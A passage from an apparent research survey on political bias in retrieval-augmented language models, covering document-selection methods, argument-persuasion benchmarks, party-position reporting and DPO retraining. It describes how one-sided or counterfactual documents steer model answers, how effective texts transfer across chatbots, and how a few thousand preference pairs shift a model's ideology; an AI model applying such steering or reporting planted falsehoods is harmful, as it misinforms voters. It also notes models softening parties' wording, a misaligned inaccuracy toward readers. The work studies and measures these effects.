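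Zhao and colleagues checked the equation by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the combinations and predicting the rest. On the political questions, R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) ranged from 0.899 to 0.987, and the average error from 0.030 to 0.081. The fit was less reliable in a parallel test of gender bias, where R² for Gemma with five documents fell to 0.398. According to the abstract, the equation predicts bias on unseen combinations in 17 of 24 settings (four models, three prompt sizes and two kinds of bias), but the paper gives no criterion for that count.

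### Choosing documents within a bias limit

Picking sides at random with the right probabilities would bring the predicted bias to zero, but it takes no account of how much relevance each switch costs. FARO starts from the 20 documents most similar to each question. Let x_{q,i,p} be 1 if document i goes into position p for question q, and 0 otherwise, and let Rel_{q,i} be the document's similarity to the question. The task is then to

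maximise Σ Rel_{q,i} × x_{q,i,p}, subject to |R_b| ≤ 0.1

The limit applies to the average over all questions, so a choice made for one question affects what is allowed for the others. With 200 questions, 20 candidates and five positions, there are 20,000 linked yes-or-no decisions.

FARO separates the questions by turning the limit into a price, μ. For a given μ, the value of putting document i in position p is

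Rel_{q,i} − (μ / |Q|) × w_p × a_{q,i}

where |Q| is the number of questions and a_{q,i} is +1 for a conservative document and −1 for a liberal one. This formula involves only one question at a time. Each question becomes a small assignment problem, in which a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best match of documents to positions. FARO tries 81 prices between −20 and 20. Among the selections whose predicted bias is within the limit, it keeps the most relevant.

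With a price of −20, 200 questions and a weight of 0.4, a conservative document gains 0.04 and a liberal one loses 0.04. Considering that position alone, the conservative document therefore wins unless the liberal one is more than 0.08 closer to the question. At a position with a weight of 0.1, the margin is 0.02.

The relevance formula gives a document the same weight in any position, so reordering the documents does not change their relevance. In the invented three-document system, a question with one conservative and two liberal documents contributes 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.5 if the conservative document comes last, and 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.1 if it comes first. A model that gives the most weight to the start of the prompt can therefore become less biased with almost no change to its input.

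### Results on political questions

The table shows measured bias with ordinary retrieval and then with FARO. The number in brackets is relevance, scaled from 0 for the least similar of the 20 candidates to 1 for the most similar.

| Model | 2 documents | 3 documents | 5 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.26 → −0.04 (0.984) | −0.24 → −0.06 (0.995) | −0.25 → 0.04 (0.999) |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.145 → −0.155 (1.000) | −0.175 → −0.14 (1.000) | −0.135 → −0.13 (1.000) |
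| Mistral 7B | −0.35 → 0.05 (0.908) | −0.36 → 0.04 (0.910) | −0.365 → 0.08 (0.893) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.38 → 0.14 (0.824) | −0.47 → 0.05 (0.809) | −0.42 → −0.04 (0.877) |

Supplying more documents did little by itself to reduce bias, even though the corpus was balanced. Llama went from −0.30 with one document to −0.25 with five, while Qwen became more liberal, from −0.32 to −0.42. FARO brought eight of the twelve systems within the limit of 0.1. The downside was negligible for Llama, probably because reordering the documents achieves much of the reduction in a model that favours early ones. Qwen weighs all positions about equally and has a strong liberal intercept, so FARO had to replace more of its documents with less similar ones.

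Gemma's bias hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weak linear fit and frequent refusals explain this, although in their held-out test Gemma was one of the two models that the equation fitted best. The relevance scores suggest a simpler cause. FARO almost always gave Gemma the most similar documents, which means that the equation had predicted a bias within the limit and FARO had nothing to correct, but the measured bias was outside the limit. An average prediction error of up to 0.08 is large compared with a tolerance of 0.1, so an operator would have to test the finished system rather than rely on the predicted score.

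The researchers also report that linear programming, the usual method for such problems, found no solution for Qwen with three or five documents, while FARO found one. Linear programming can use fractions of documents, so it should be able to match any selection of whole documents that meets the limit. In these two cases, FARO's predicted score probably exceeded the limit slightly, which its design permits, and the measured score happened to fall within it.

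Gemma's scores are especially hard to interpret because it refused many questions. It refused 89% when given no documents, 15.5% with one document and 33.5% with five. Among the questions it answered, its score was about −0.20 with one document or five, so the slightly smaller raw bias with five documents came from answering less often. The paper gives no refusal rates for the systems after FARO had chosen their documents.

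FARO also balances documents only on average. It makes its switches wherever they do the least harm, so one user may receive mostly conservative documents about housing while another receives mostly liberal ones about policing. It needs a political label for every document, which few real collections have. In the gender test, where the corpus leaned heavily toward men, FARO missed the limit for three of the four models when they were given five documents. All the evidence comes from models with seven to nine billion parameters choosing between two options.

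### A quota for every question

A system can instead balance the documents for each question separately. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested this on 210 contested questions with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote answers of three to five sentences. They first tilted the corpus by adding factually accurate documents that argued for only one side. GPT-5 mini then scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition in the question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the pro-and-con documents on a topic, the mean score was +0.373 with the corpus tilted toward support and −0.325 with it tilted toward opposition. With a share of only 6.4%, the means were still +0.115 and −0.129.

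The remedy was a fixed quota. A small classifier labelled the top 20 documents, and the system gave the language model the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing documents and one neutral document. If a category had too few documents, the system searched down to rank 50, then filled any remaining places by rank alone. At the 18.9% level, the quota reduced the scores to +0.153 and +0.038, compared with +0.330 and −0.234 when five of the top 20 were picked at random.

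Yang and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard method that penalises a document for resembling those already chosen. With MMR, the scores were +0.197 and −0.148. Only the second, from the corpus tilted toward opposition, was clearly worse than the quota's. In that corpus, MMR selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, 0.90 per question against 0.99, yet the answers still leaned toward opposition. The split between the sides evidently mattered more than the number of added documents.

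*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) explains why general-purpose diversity methods can fail here. Opposing texts on an issue often share vocabulary, so their vectors lie close together, and a method that penalises similarity may drop one of them. *PRISM* (2025) avoids this by measuring political distance with a separate set of vectors, but it must still balance similarity to the question against political diversity.

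The quota depends on the classifier, which labelled about 90% of the added documents correctly. Most of its mistakes confused support with opposition. In the corpus tilted toward support, 30.5% of questions had at least one mislabelled document among the five. The scores are also a poor measure of left-right lean. Supporting a proposition is a left-wing answer to some questions and a right-wing answer to others, so a model's political lean could cancel out in the average.

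### Searching once for each viewpoint

A quota can't work if the search finds no documents for one of the sides. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) collected about 3,200 contentious questions from surveys and debate sites, each with two or more viewpoints, and checked whether the top results covered every viewpoint. The best combination of embedder and corpus did so for only about 40% of questions. Searching Wikipedia with the same embedder did so for 18%, so the choice of corpus alone can leave a side out.

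*MULTI3IR* (2026) found that the top 20 results clustered around one dominant viewpoint. When the researchers instead searched with a description of each viewpoint and took results from each list in turn, the missing documents appeared. The corpus contained these documents and the embedder could find them, so the paper attributes the clustering to the use of a single vector for the question, which pointed toward only one group.

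For the minimum-wage question, a system could run one search on gains in pay and living standards and another on job losses and costs to small firms. *WARP* (2026) does something similar with online sellers' opinions, using separate queries for good experiences, complaints and factual information. Rewriting the query doesn't always help, however. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 list possible viewpoints and used them to guide the search, which helped their strongest general embedder but not every combination of embedder and corpus. If the model that lists the viewpoints has a political lean, it may also describe one side's case well and caricature the other's, and the search will return documents that fit those descriptions.

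### Getting every document into the answer

A model given documents from both sides of a debate can still favour one. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, gave GPT-4 six documents on whether the European Union should expand. It cited three, and most of its points favoured expansion. Their alternative is structured like a panel discussion. One model call plans the topics, then a moderator selects the documents relevant to each topic and writes a separate question for each selected document. A "speaker" call then reads passages from a single document and lists its points for "yes" and for "no". The model writes the summary only after these points are in an outline.

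Balepur and colleagues tested the method on 473 yes-or-no questions with about ten documents each. On the 183 questions from a debate site, three-paragraph summaries written from the panel's outline cited 87% of the documents, compared with 59% for summaries written from one long prompt. For single paragraphs, the figures were 61% and 28%. The panel's summaries also cited a more even mix of yes and no documents, and readers rated them as more balanced (4.03 out of 5, against 3.55) and about as readable. Most of the improvement came from reading the documents separately. When the researchers put all the speakers' material into one prompt, the share of documents that reached the outline fell from 78% to 46%.

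These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may overlook fewer documents in a long prompt. The method also needs many model calls for one answer. A citation shows that a document was used but not how much space the summary gave its argument, so a summary could cite five documents on each side and still give one side the stronger points.

### Screening sources for biased language

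*Bias Mitigation Agent* (Singh, Muppiri and Ngu, 2025) rejects biased sources instead of balancing them. A manager program coordinates several model-based agents. One retrieves candidate news articles, and a text classifier labels each article biased or unbiased, with a confidence score. A selector then takes the most relevant article that the classifier labels unbiased with a confidence of at least 0.7. If none qualifies, the system rewrites the query and searches again, and it relaxes the rule on the last attempt.

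With GPT-4o-mini running the agents, the number of results that the classifier labelled biased fell from 55 to 10 across 112 queries (from 49.11% to 8.93%). The paper reports this relative fall as an 81.82% reduction in bias. With the same selection method, the relative fall was about 65% for GPT-4.1 and 47% for GPT-4.1-mini. The screening increased GPT-4o-mini's average response time from 18 to 41 seconds.

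The classifier that screened the articles also scored the results, so the test mainly shows that the selector followed its instructions. An independent judge might find much less improvement. The classifier's label also doesn't indicate which side an article supports, so a system that always chose calmly worded articles from one side would have a bias rate of zero by this measure but a bias score of −1 or +1 by the one Zhao and colleagues use. Screening may remove loaded language, but a separate check is still needed to determine which side the sources support.

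### When equal numbers mislead

Retrieving equal numbers of documents for each side suits disagreements over values, such as how heavily a government should tax carbon, much better than questions with a settled answer. If a user asks whether human activity is warming the planet, two documents for and two against would suggest that climate scientists are evenly divided. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge this risk and restrict their task to questions where both answers are equally valid, which excludes "Is the earth flat?" A deployed system receives both kinds of question, so it has to tell them apart.

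Agrawal and colleagues distinguish factual questions from questions of opinion by what more evidence should do. For a factual question, such as the rate of corporate tax, further documents should narrow the answer to a single value. If the question is what small-business owners think of tax policy, further documents should give a more accurate picture of the disagreement, and a system that narrows it to one answer has made a mistake. The retrieved documents should match the spread of opinion in the population rather than split evenly, so if 70% of owners oppose a policy, about 70% of the documents should express that view.

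They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. If opposition is at −1 and support at +1, turning an even split into 70% opposition means moving 20% of the documents a distance of 2, so the mismatch is 0.4. In tests on seller forums and hotel reviews, labelling documents by opinion before indexing them cut this distance by 18–48%. On the forums, however, the results became less representative of who was speaking, because they covered a narrower range of business sizes.

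Matching the spread of opinion has weaknesses in politics. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the population's views from the corpus, but a collection of news articles or campaign material reflects who publishes most. An organisation could change the target by flooding the corpus with one-sided texts. The quota that Yang and colleagues tested is designed to resist such flooding. A proportional system may also leave a small minority with no document when only five fit in the prompt. One of the scoring rules in *WARP* instead rewards answers that include rare opinions, even if those opinions receive disproportionate space.

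Many political questions mix facts and values. A debate over raising the minimum wage, for example, involves both how many jobs the increase would eliminate and whether higher pay for most low-paid workers would justify some job losses. The first question is empirical, so the quality of a study should count for more than its politics. The second depends on values, so documents from each side are appropriate. A system could split the debate this way and select documents differently for each part, but someone would have to decide which parts are factual, and the parties often disagree about that too.

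## Experiments that test whether evidence overrides the model's lean

Balanced documents do little to reduce bias if they don't affect the model's answers. In the retrieval experiments, any lean that remained with balanced documents showed up only as the intercept of a fitted line, and the retriever and the corpus also affected the result. Other researchers use no retriever and instead choose or write the texts themselves, put them in the prompt, and compare the model's stance with and without them. Some ask the model for its own opinion, and others ask it to report a political party's position.

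### Arguments on 107 issues

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces the MillStone benchmark, which covers 107 American controversies, ranging from gun control and abortion to whether golf is a sport. The benchmark uses 517 human-written arguments in favour and 498 against, all from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on both sides of each question. As with the scores that Yang and colleagues used, a "for" answer is not consistently left-wing or right-wing. MillStone therefore tests whether a model's starting position on each issue persists, which is related to a left-right lean but not the same thing.

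The researchers worded each question in six neutral ways, swapped the order of the two positions in half of them, and told the model to choose A or B. They asked each question with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for both sides. They ran each wording 15 times, which gave 90 answers per issue for the baseline without arguments. Five models answered all 107 issues: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 405 billion parameters. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues, on which the first five models had disagreed sharply.

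When given no arguments, the models often took a firm side. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6%), at least 95% of the answers supported the same position. On 21 issues, all five fully tested models leaned that heavily in the same direction. For example, they opposed school book bans and supported net neutrality.

Some of this firmness may come from the test itself. All five models chose the "for" side on most issues, and Llama 8B did so on 78.8% of them, which suggests a general tendency to say yes. On medical marijuana, the models' average support was 83.3%, or five-sixths. Every model giving the opposite answer to one of the six wordings would produce this figure, and a labelling error in that wording is a more likely cause than a quirk they all share. Average support for space colonisation was also exactly 83.3%.

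Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that the models are open-minded on most issues. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, split evenly on whether to remove historic statues. With arguments only for removal, it supported removal every time, and with arguments only against, it opposed removal 97.2% of the time. When it saw three arguments for one side and one for the other, it shifted less, supporting removal 93.3% of the time when most arguments favoured it and opposing removal 59.4% of the time when most were against.

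In the most dramatic example, Llama 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, 100% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Adding a single favourable argument cut that share to 6.7%. The 100% was measured after the model had read one-sided arguments, so the drop does not show that one argument overturned the model's original lean. The model may instead have favoured the law to begin with, in which case one supporting argument was enough to return it to that position, even though opposing arguments outnumbered it three to one. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument moved the answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

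Each of the five fully tested models also had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not move it. Four of the models sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the arguments. For example, arguments against a TikTok ban made Llama 8B 12.2 points more likely to support one. Most of these shifts were small, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku had 13 of them, averaging 1.1 points, or one answer in 90.

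### Refusals that disappear when evidence is present

Claude Opus 4 had 26 backward shifts, more than any other model, because of its refusals. When the prompt contained no arguments, it declined to choose a position in 83.3% of its answers on gun control, 68.9% on sanctuary cities and 37.8% on abortion. The other models refused 0.2% of the time on average. When the prompt contained arguments of any kind, even equal numbers for each side, Opus 4 almost always picked a position. Gemma's refusals also largely disappeared when Zhao and colleagues gave it a document.

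Refusals distort the comparison, as they do for Gemma. On gun control, 13 of Opus 4's 90 baseline answers were in favour, two were against and 75 were refusals. Suppose that arguments against gun control ended the refusals and left 40% of answers in favour. Support would appear to rise from 14% to 40%, but among answers that took a side it would fall from 87% to 40%.

Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model not to share its political views. If so, the training covered direct questions much better than questions that come with reading material. A prompt full of arguments may resemble a request to judge a debate, which the model treats as an ordinary task. A developer who tests a chatbot's neutrality without web search could therefore miss opinions it gives when search is on.

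### What the open-mindedness score counts

MillStone condenses these results into one score per model. For each issue, the score is

OM = (100/9) × Σ w_c × |p_c − p_0| × flip_c

Here p_0 is the share of answers in favour when the model reads no arguments, and p_c is the share when it reads arrangement c. The term flip_c is 1 if the most common answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_c is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for three against one and 1 for one-sided arguments. The divisor 9 is the total weight of the balanced arrangement and both directions of each unbalanced one (3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1). In the researchers' example, a model goes from 67% in favour to 14% after reading three arguments against and one for. That contributes 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 to the sum, or 11.8 points to the issue's score.

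Because the score counts only flips, a model that falls from 100% in favour to 55% scores zero, while one that moves from 51% to 49% scores slightly above zero. The scale is also hard to interpret. A model that starts wholly on one side, always follows the majority of the arguments and splits evenly when they are balanced would score only 33 out of 100. To score higher, it would have to abandon its starting side even when the arguments were balanced.

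Scores ranged from 5.19 for Llama 405B to 7.14 for Opus 4 on the full set, and from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3 on the ten most disputed issues. They look low partly because of the scale, so they are not evidence that models mostly ignore arguments. Opus 4's lead on the full set is also doubtful, because where refusal was its most common baseline response, taking either side after reading arguments would count as a flip.

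### From single sentences to whole books

MillStone's arguments come from a reference work and are about a paragraph long. Much shorter arguments move models less. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) gave nine models arguments of a clause or two on 24 issues, most of them international disputes. An argument against the model's position changed its stance in 45 of 216 cases. A pair of arguments, one from each side, changed it in 37, and reversing the question's framing changed it in 27, so some of the changes probably had little to do with evidence. In 118 cases, no method changed the stance, including translation into the languages of the countries involved. No model changed its stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed, and DeepSeek kept supporting the Chinese government's positions on Tibet and the South China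 Sea.

Several short arguments together work somewhat better. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five models with three to seven one-sentence arguments on each of 30 historical, political and religious questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered "no" to 90% of the questions at first and still answered "no" to 57% when given arguments for "yes". Across the experiment, most answers that began as negative or neutral did not become positive. Answers to political questions changed most often and answers to religious questions least. Adding more arguments did not consistently increase their persuasive effect.

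*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 51 survey questions, on subjects such as gun control and abortion, before and after they read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. The reading included the conservative policy programme *Mandate for Leadership* and Amartya Sen's *Development as Freedom*. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 to 18.4% and GPT-5 to 13.5%, generally toward the text's political position. When the models did their own web research on the same material, they changed only 1.7–10.8% of their answers, perhaps because the research program kept short excerpts and summaries instead of long passages.

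These percentages show that a model can take on some of a text's politics while processing it for another purpose. They do not show that a book is weaker evidence than a ProCon argument, because most of the books were not written to answer the survey questions, whereas every ProCon argument addressed its issue directly.

### Reporting a party's position

Asking a model what a party thinks is a different test, because the supplied text can determine the correct answer. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) used 485 party positions on policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, German and Dutch voting guides that also record the parties' reasons. The positions came from the two countries' 2025 national elections and covered seven German parties and eight Dutch ones. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each party's reasons as a passage of four to six sentences. The three tested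 models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, then had to use the passage to explain the party's position in their own words, and to say so if the passage did not contain the answer.

The researchers altered the evidence in five ways. Three other language models judged every answer against a list of yes-or-no questions, deciding each by majority vote. The questions covered whether the answer was faithful to the evidence, whether its wording was impartial, and whether its confidence matched what the evidence allowed. The table gives the average pass rate for the German election.

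| Evidence | What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A passage stating the party's position | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of clear |
| Counterfactual | A passage giving the party the position of a distant opponent | Within 1 point of clear |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage that discusses the issue but hides the position | 85% |
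| Contradictory | Two passages giving the party opposite positions | 80% |

The counterfactual result is the clearest case of a document overriding what a model learned in training. For example, the German Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) support military aid to Ukraine, but a model would be given a document saying they oppose it and would pass by reporting that they do. All three models reported such false positions almost as reliably as true ones. The benchmark counts these answers as faithful, but they would misinform a voter who relied on them.

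The models did worse when the evidence did not settle the question. With no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen almost always noted that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. With vague passages, 39% of answers did not mention that the position was unclear, and 24% added claims that the passage did not contain. When German passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first one, while Claude tended to mention both without fully covering either.

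All three models also softened the parties' rhetoric, in 9% to 17% of answers depending on the judge. GPT-5.4 did this most. In the German test, softening rose by about 13 points when the passage contradicted the party's real position. The largest differences between parties involved the hard-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. The judges agreed less about softening than about any other question, and no human checked their verdicts. Gemini's rewriting had also doubled the frequency of emphatic words such as "absolutely", so some of the emphasis the models removed may not have come from the parties.

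Scores differed little between parties when the evidence was clear, ranging from 94% to 99% for German parties, but differed more when it was not. With no passage, Qwen scored 28 points lower for Die Linke than for the other German parties because it answered from memory more often. In the Dutch test, it also answered from memory more often for the Socialist Party and the hard-right PVV. For two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Dutch farmers' party BBB, models tended to merge contradictory passages into a single position instead of pointing out the conflict. These errors do not follow a left-right pattern, so Polistemics offers little evidence that a general left lean distorts how models report party positions. What the models have learned about each party seems to matter more.

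### Why a lean can survive the evidence

Researchers have proposed several explanations, but they have tested most of them on factual questions rather than political ones. The oldest is that a model's strong memory outweighs weak evidence. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) describes two earlier experiments that seemed to disagree about this. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent passages supporting false answers, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with one name swapped still contains details that fit the original.

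Jeripity Venkata's test paired each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, with one false sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. All five models tested followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of the most obscure questions but 53.8% of the most popular ones. These results are direct evidence that models resist false statements more when they have a strong memory of the fact or have already committed to an answer.

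Model size and prompt wording also affect whether models follow the evidence they are given. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements, mostly about capital cities. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, although some small models seemed to accept the false statement only because they did not know the true answer. Every model was more likely to follow the false claim when it appeared in a coherent passage of about 120 tokens than in a single sentence. Rephrasing the question could change a model's reliance on memory by up to 95 points. This sensitivity to phrasing may explain why Kim and colleagues, whose prompt told models to answer from the context, found that larger models in the Llama family relied less on memory.

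Findings about facts such as who directed a film may not apply to politics. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) covers both changing and disputed facts, and reports that a fact's changeability predicted models' resistance to evidence better than its popularity. The closest political evidence comes from Kaur's *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), which gave four older models arguments about statements from the Political Compass Test. The models' answers stayed stable on whether governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public, but shifted easily on whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation. This fits the idea that near-consensus views resist argument, but Kaur did not measure how strongly the models held each view beforehand.

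Another explanation is that models favour evidence that confirms their prior beliefs. Jeripity Venkata notes that Xie and colleagues found this bias in 2024 experiments where passages conflicted. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, the bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and it weakened when a model reasoned at length before answering. The political evidence is less direct. In Polistemics, the first of two contradictory passages usually matched the party's real position, so models that preferred it could have been favouring familiar content or simply the first passage. The preference did not appear in the Dutch data. Testing the passages in both orders would separate the two explanations.

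Models may also use memory to fill gaps in vague evidence. Polistemics shows that vague passages lead to unsupported claims, but it does not show where those claims come from. A model could be recalling the party's programme or guessing. Peters and colleagues say that they inferred the influence of party memories from patterns in the answers and did not measure it.

To test whether party names act as cues, the researchers replaced each name with a label such as "Party A". With vague passages, most parties' scores rose slightly, as one would expect if the name had prompted the model to fill in details from memory. But BSW's scores fell under GPT-5.4 and Qwen, so removing the name does not always help. With clear German passages, hiding the names made GPT-5.4 soften the language less, and the AfD's score improved most. Asking for answers in English also narrowed the differences in softening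 between German parties. The evidence and the parties' positions stayed the same in these tests, so the name and the output language must have affected the wording.

Politically loaded wording in a question can change a model's answer even when no document is supplied. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. A document's wording might also shift an answer independently of its argument, but the researchers did not test this.

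### Is the model weighing arguments or picking up a signal?

A model's change of stance after reading an argument does not prove that the argument caused it. Kaur interprets the shifts as sycophancy. Cisneros-Velarde tested this interpretation by replacing each question's arguments with ones written for other questions. The replacements produced fewer positive answers in most settings, which Cisneros-Velarde takes as evidence that content matters more than pleasing the user. The test shows that relevance matters, but it doesn't rule out sycophancy, because a user who supplies five arguments against a tax also signals which answer they want, and replacing those with arguments about an unrelated war removes that signal.

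Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question and left the rest of the book in place. For conservative texts, Grok 4's rate of change stayed between 83% and 90% on ten selected topics, compared with 90% for the full text. They conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than specific information about the topic. But ten relevant sentences alone produced a rate of 77%, so direct arguments were almost as effective as the whole book. Their method of finding relevant sentences could also have missed some.

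The results of the two experiments are compatible. A conservative book still leans right without its passages on the topic in question, whereas arguments borrowed from unrelated questions have no consistent politics. A model may respond both to arguments and to the general politics of the text it is given. If so, an operator who removes every passage about abortion from a partisan source could still see the source's influence in answers about abortion.

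### When a model should follow its documents

Whether a model follows the evidence depends heavily on the prompt. When Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence nearly 100% of the time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Whether a lean persists therefore depends partly on the task. Current models will report what a clear passage says, whatever they remember, but a lean is more likely to show when the question asks for a judgement, the evidence is thin or ambiguous, or the model has already answered. A chatbot that gives an opinion before searching for sources is likely to be harder to correct than one that searches first.

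A model that follows the documents it is given can tell voters about a party's current programme, even if the programme changed after the model's training ended. Readers can also check its answers against those documents, which they cannot do when a model answers from memory. But whoever supplies the documents can set the stance. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say how open-minded a model ought to be, and point out that their score also measures how easily someone could manipulate the model. Arguments that moved one model tended to move others, with a median correlation of 0.72 within a model family and 0.51 across families. A lobby group that found an effective text for one chatbot could therefore expect it to work, to some extent, on several.

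A model can reduce this problem by attributing claims to their sources. It can report that a think tank predicts job losses without predicting them itself, and it can say when its sources conflict or leave a question open. MillStone's forced choice between A and B rules out such answers, while Polistemics rewards them. GPT-5.4's refusals to guess without evidence show that models can learn some of this restraint. But attribution does not help when the document misstates a party's position, as in the counterfactual test. A model could reject passages that contradict its memory, but it would then also reject accurate reports that a party has changed its policy. To distinguish these reports from forgeries, the system needs information about where the passage came from, which the text alone can't provide.

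## Experiments that retrain the model

Choosing better documents does not change a model's existing political lean, which can return whenever the evidence is thin or missing. Retraining changes the lean itself by altering the model's weights. It therefore also affects answers the model gives without documents, but it can change unrelated behaviour too.

Developers use three main methods to retrain models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a set of example answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers often combine these methods with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so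 a single graphics processor can be enough.

### What the DPO loss rewards

A DPO example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. In one example from *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024), the prompt asked for an analysis of President Biden's effect on the American economy and society. The preferred answer described "devastating consequences" that had harmed millions of Americans, and the rejected answer described positive consequences that had improved millions of lives.

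Training compares the current model, π_θ, with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. Each answer gets an implicit reward for how much more likely it has become:

r(x, y) = β × log [ π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The loss depends on the gap between the two rewards:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a given change in probability affects the rewards. At the start the two models are identical, so both rewards are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the critical answer by 5 and lowers that of the favourable answer by 10, then with Agiza and colleagues' β of 0.1 the rewards are 0.5 and −1.0, the gap is 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.20. Swapping the labels on the two answers would train the model towards the favourable answer instead.

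The formula has no term for political balance, so any balance has to come from the choice of pairs. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies the same loss to get unbiased summaries from a model given a biased prompt.

Mixing left-preferring and right-preferring pairs in equal numbers does not centre a model either. Suppose a share p of the pairs on some question prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. Minimising the average loss gives

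new odds of A over B = old odds × [ p / (1 − p) ]^(1/β)

If p is 0.5, the multiplier is 1, so a model that favoured A by nine to one still does. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Real training stops well before this minimum, but the formula shows how balanced pairs can preserve an old lean while slightly unbalanced ones create a strong new one. SFT has a different minimum, at which the model would in theory give answer A with probability p, whatever it favoured before.

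### Moving a lean and centring it

Agiza and colleagues studied how easily someone could give a model an ideology. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a mostly conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning communities on Reddit. They used Llama 3 70B to filter the posts, write an instruction that each post could answer, and write an opposing answer to each instruction. This produced 2,800 right-leaning preference pairs and 2,300 left-leaning ones.

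Training on right-leaning pairs moved both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the right, and training on left-leaning pairs moved Llama to the left. Mistral also shifted left after fine-tuning on left-leaning examples without pairs. The shifts were clear, although the measurements were rough. GPT-4 rated answers to a handful of questions, such as what the model thought of Donald Trump, and the only other test was the Political Compass. A few thousand machine-written examples and one graphics processor were enough to shift a model in either direction. Neither dataset was designed to produce centrist answers, so the experiment does not show that the same method can move a model to the centre.

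Another pair in the right-leaning data was about how the model checks its sources. The preferred answer relied on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one cross-checked several outlets, including the New York Times and the BBC. Training on such pairs may therefore change which documents a model relies on as well as the opinions it expresses, although Agiza and colleagues did not test that.

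*Digital Pantheon* (2026) uses DPO to move a model away from neutrality on purpose, because its simulation needed Gemma 3 27B to answer as a political party. After SFT, the model wrote "we will" instead of "the party proposes", but according to the paper it kept its underlying tendency towards encyclopaedic neutrality. The DPO stage then used neutral and opposing answers as the rejected examples.

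Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of centring in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took 200 American survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers, and had a language model reword some of them for training. They built eleven training sets, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters, using either SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method), or both in either order. The agreement score is the share of Democratic answers among the model's answers that matched either party, so 0.5 means equal agreement with both.

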